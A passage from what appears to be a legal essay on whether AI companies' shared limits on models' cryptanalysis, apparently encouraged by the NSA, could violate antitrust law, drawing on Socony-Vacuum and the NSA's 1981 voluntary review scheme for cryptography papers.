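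The government's role is just as unclear. Wheatley cites a Reuters report that the NSA wants to limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in encryption and to get a first look at any discoveries made with AI. The agency is also considering requiring researchers at AI companies to hold security clearances. The companies may have adopted the safeguards on their own or in response to the agency. If officials used threats to get the safeguards, Adler's complaint would be mainly against those officials, under the coercion tests that courts apply to other government pressure.

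In the same statement, the companies called testing their models' ability to break encryption "best practice", because people trust systems that have withstood such attempts. Adler is attempting the same thing. A filter that cannot distinguish her from a criminal will block some of the work that the companies say makes encryption trustworthy, so letting researchers prove who they are would do more for security than a total ban.

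### Approval from officials

If the companies did make an agreement with each other, the NSA's approval would not excuse it. The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). During the Depression, small refiners in the Midwest had more petrol than they could store and sold it cheaply. The major oil companies arranged for each major to buy the surplus of one or more small refiners, known as "dancing partners". This kept the market price up, and dealers' prices rose with it.

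The companies said the government had wanted this. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, had asked an oil executive to organise committees to stop price wars, and federal officials knew about the buying. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions anyway. Under a recovery law then in force, businesses could obtain immunity for arrangements the government formally approved, but the oil companies had never obtained that approval. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that even if officials had "winked at" the programmes, "no immunity would have thereby been obtained".

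An informal request from the NSA has the same defect. The request may be sincere and even wise, but Congress has not given the agency power to suspend antitrust law this way. Relying on one part of the government to bind another is also risky, as the oil companies found when the Justice Department prosecuted them for conduct that Interior Department officials had encouraged.

The security reason still makes it more believable that each company decided separately, and it might also support a limited agreement under the rule of reason. Software companies have long kept a newly reported flaw quiet until the software's maker can fix it, which gives customers a safer product. Because that argument is about a benefit to buyers, it avoids the engineers' mistake of telling a court that competition itself is dangerous.

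It works best for a limited delay. A programmer can repair faulty software in days, but a weakness in the mathematics can't be repaired, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish doing so in the first half of 2027, while hospitals and small banks may need far longer. An agreement to stay silent until everyone has finished could last for decades.

A judge asked to stop such an agreement would also have to consider the public interest. The judge might bar the companies from binding each other but let each one keep its safeguards and continue to withhold its own findings, and would have little reason to order anyone to publish an attack.

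### The review scheme of 1981

The NSA had tried to manage other people's cryptography before. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineers' society that publishing research on codes might violate arms export rules. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an arrangement with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents them, set up a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel.

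The group rejected compulsory review and in February 1981 recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and authors and journals remained free to publish. Only Davida dissented, because he thought researchers should accept no restraint.

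Many researchers took part, at least for a time, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The practice seems to have faded as the field grew. The scheme raised no serious antitrust question, because each author dealt with the agency separately and made no promise to other authors to hold back a paper. Its terms were public, so an author knew in advance what the NSA could ask and how to contest it. If the 2026 reports are right, the agency has now asked companies to stop the research as well as delay publication, under undisclosed terms.

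Even the voluntary scheme could put pressure on an author who had an employer to consider. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, designed two new ciphers, and the company sent his paper to the NSA for review. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.
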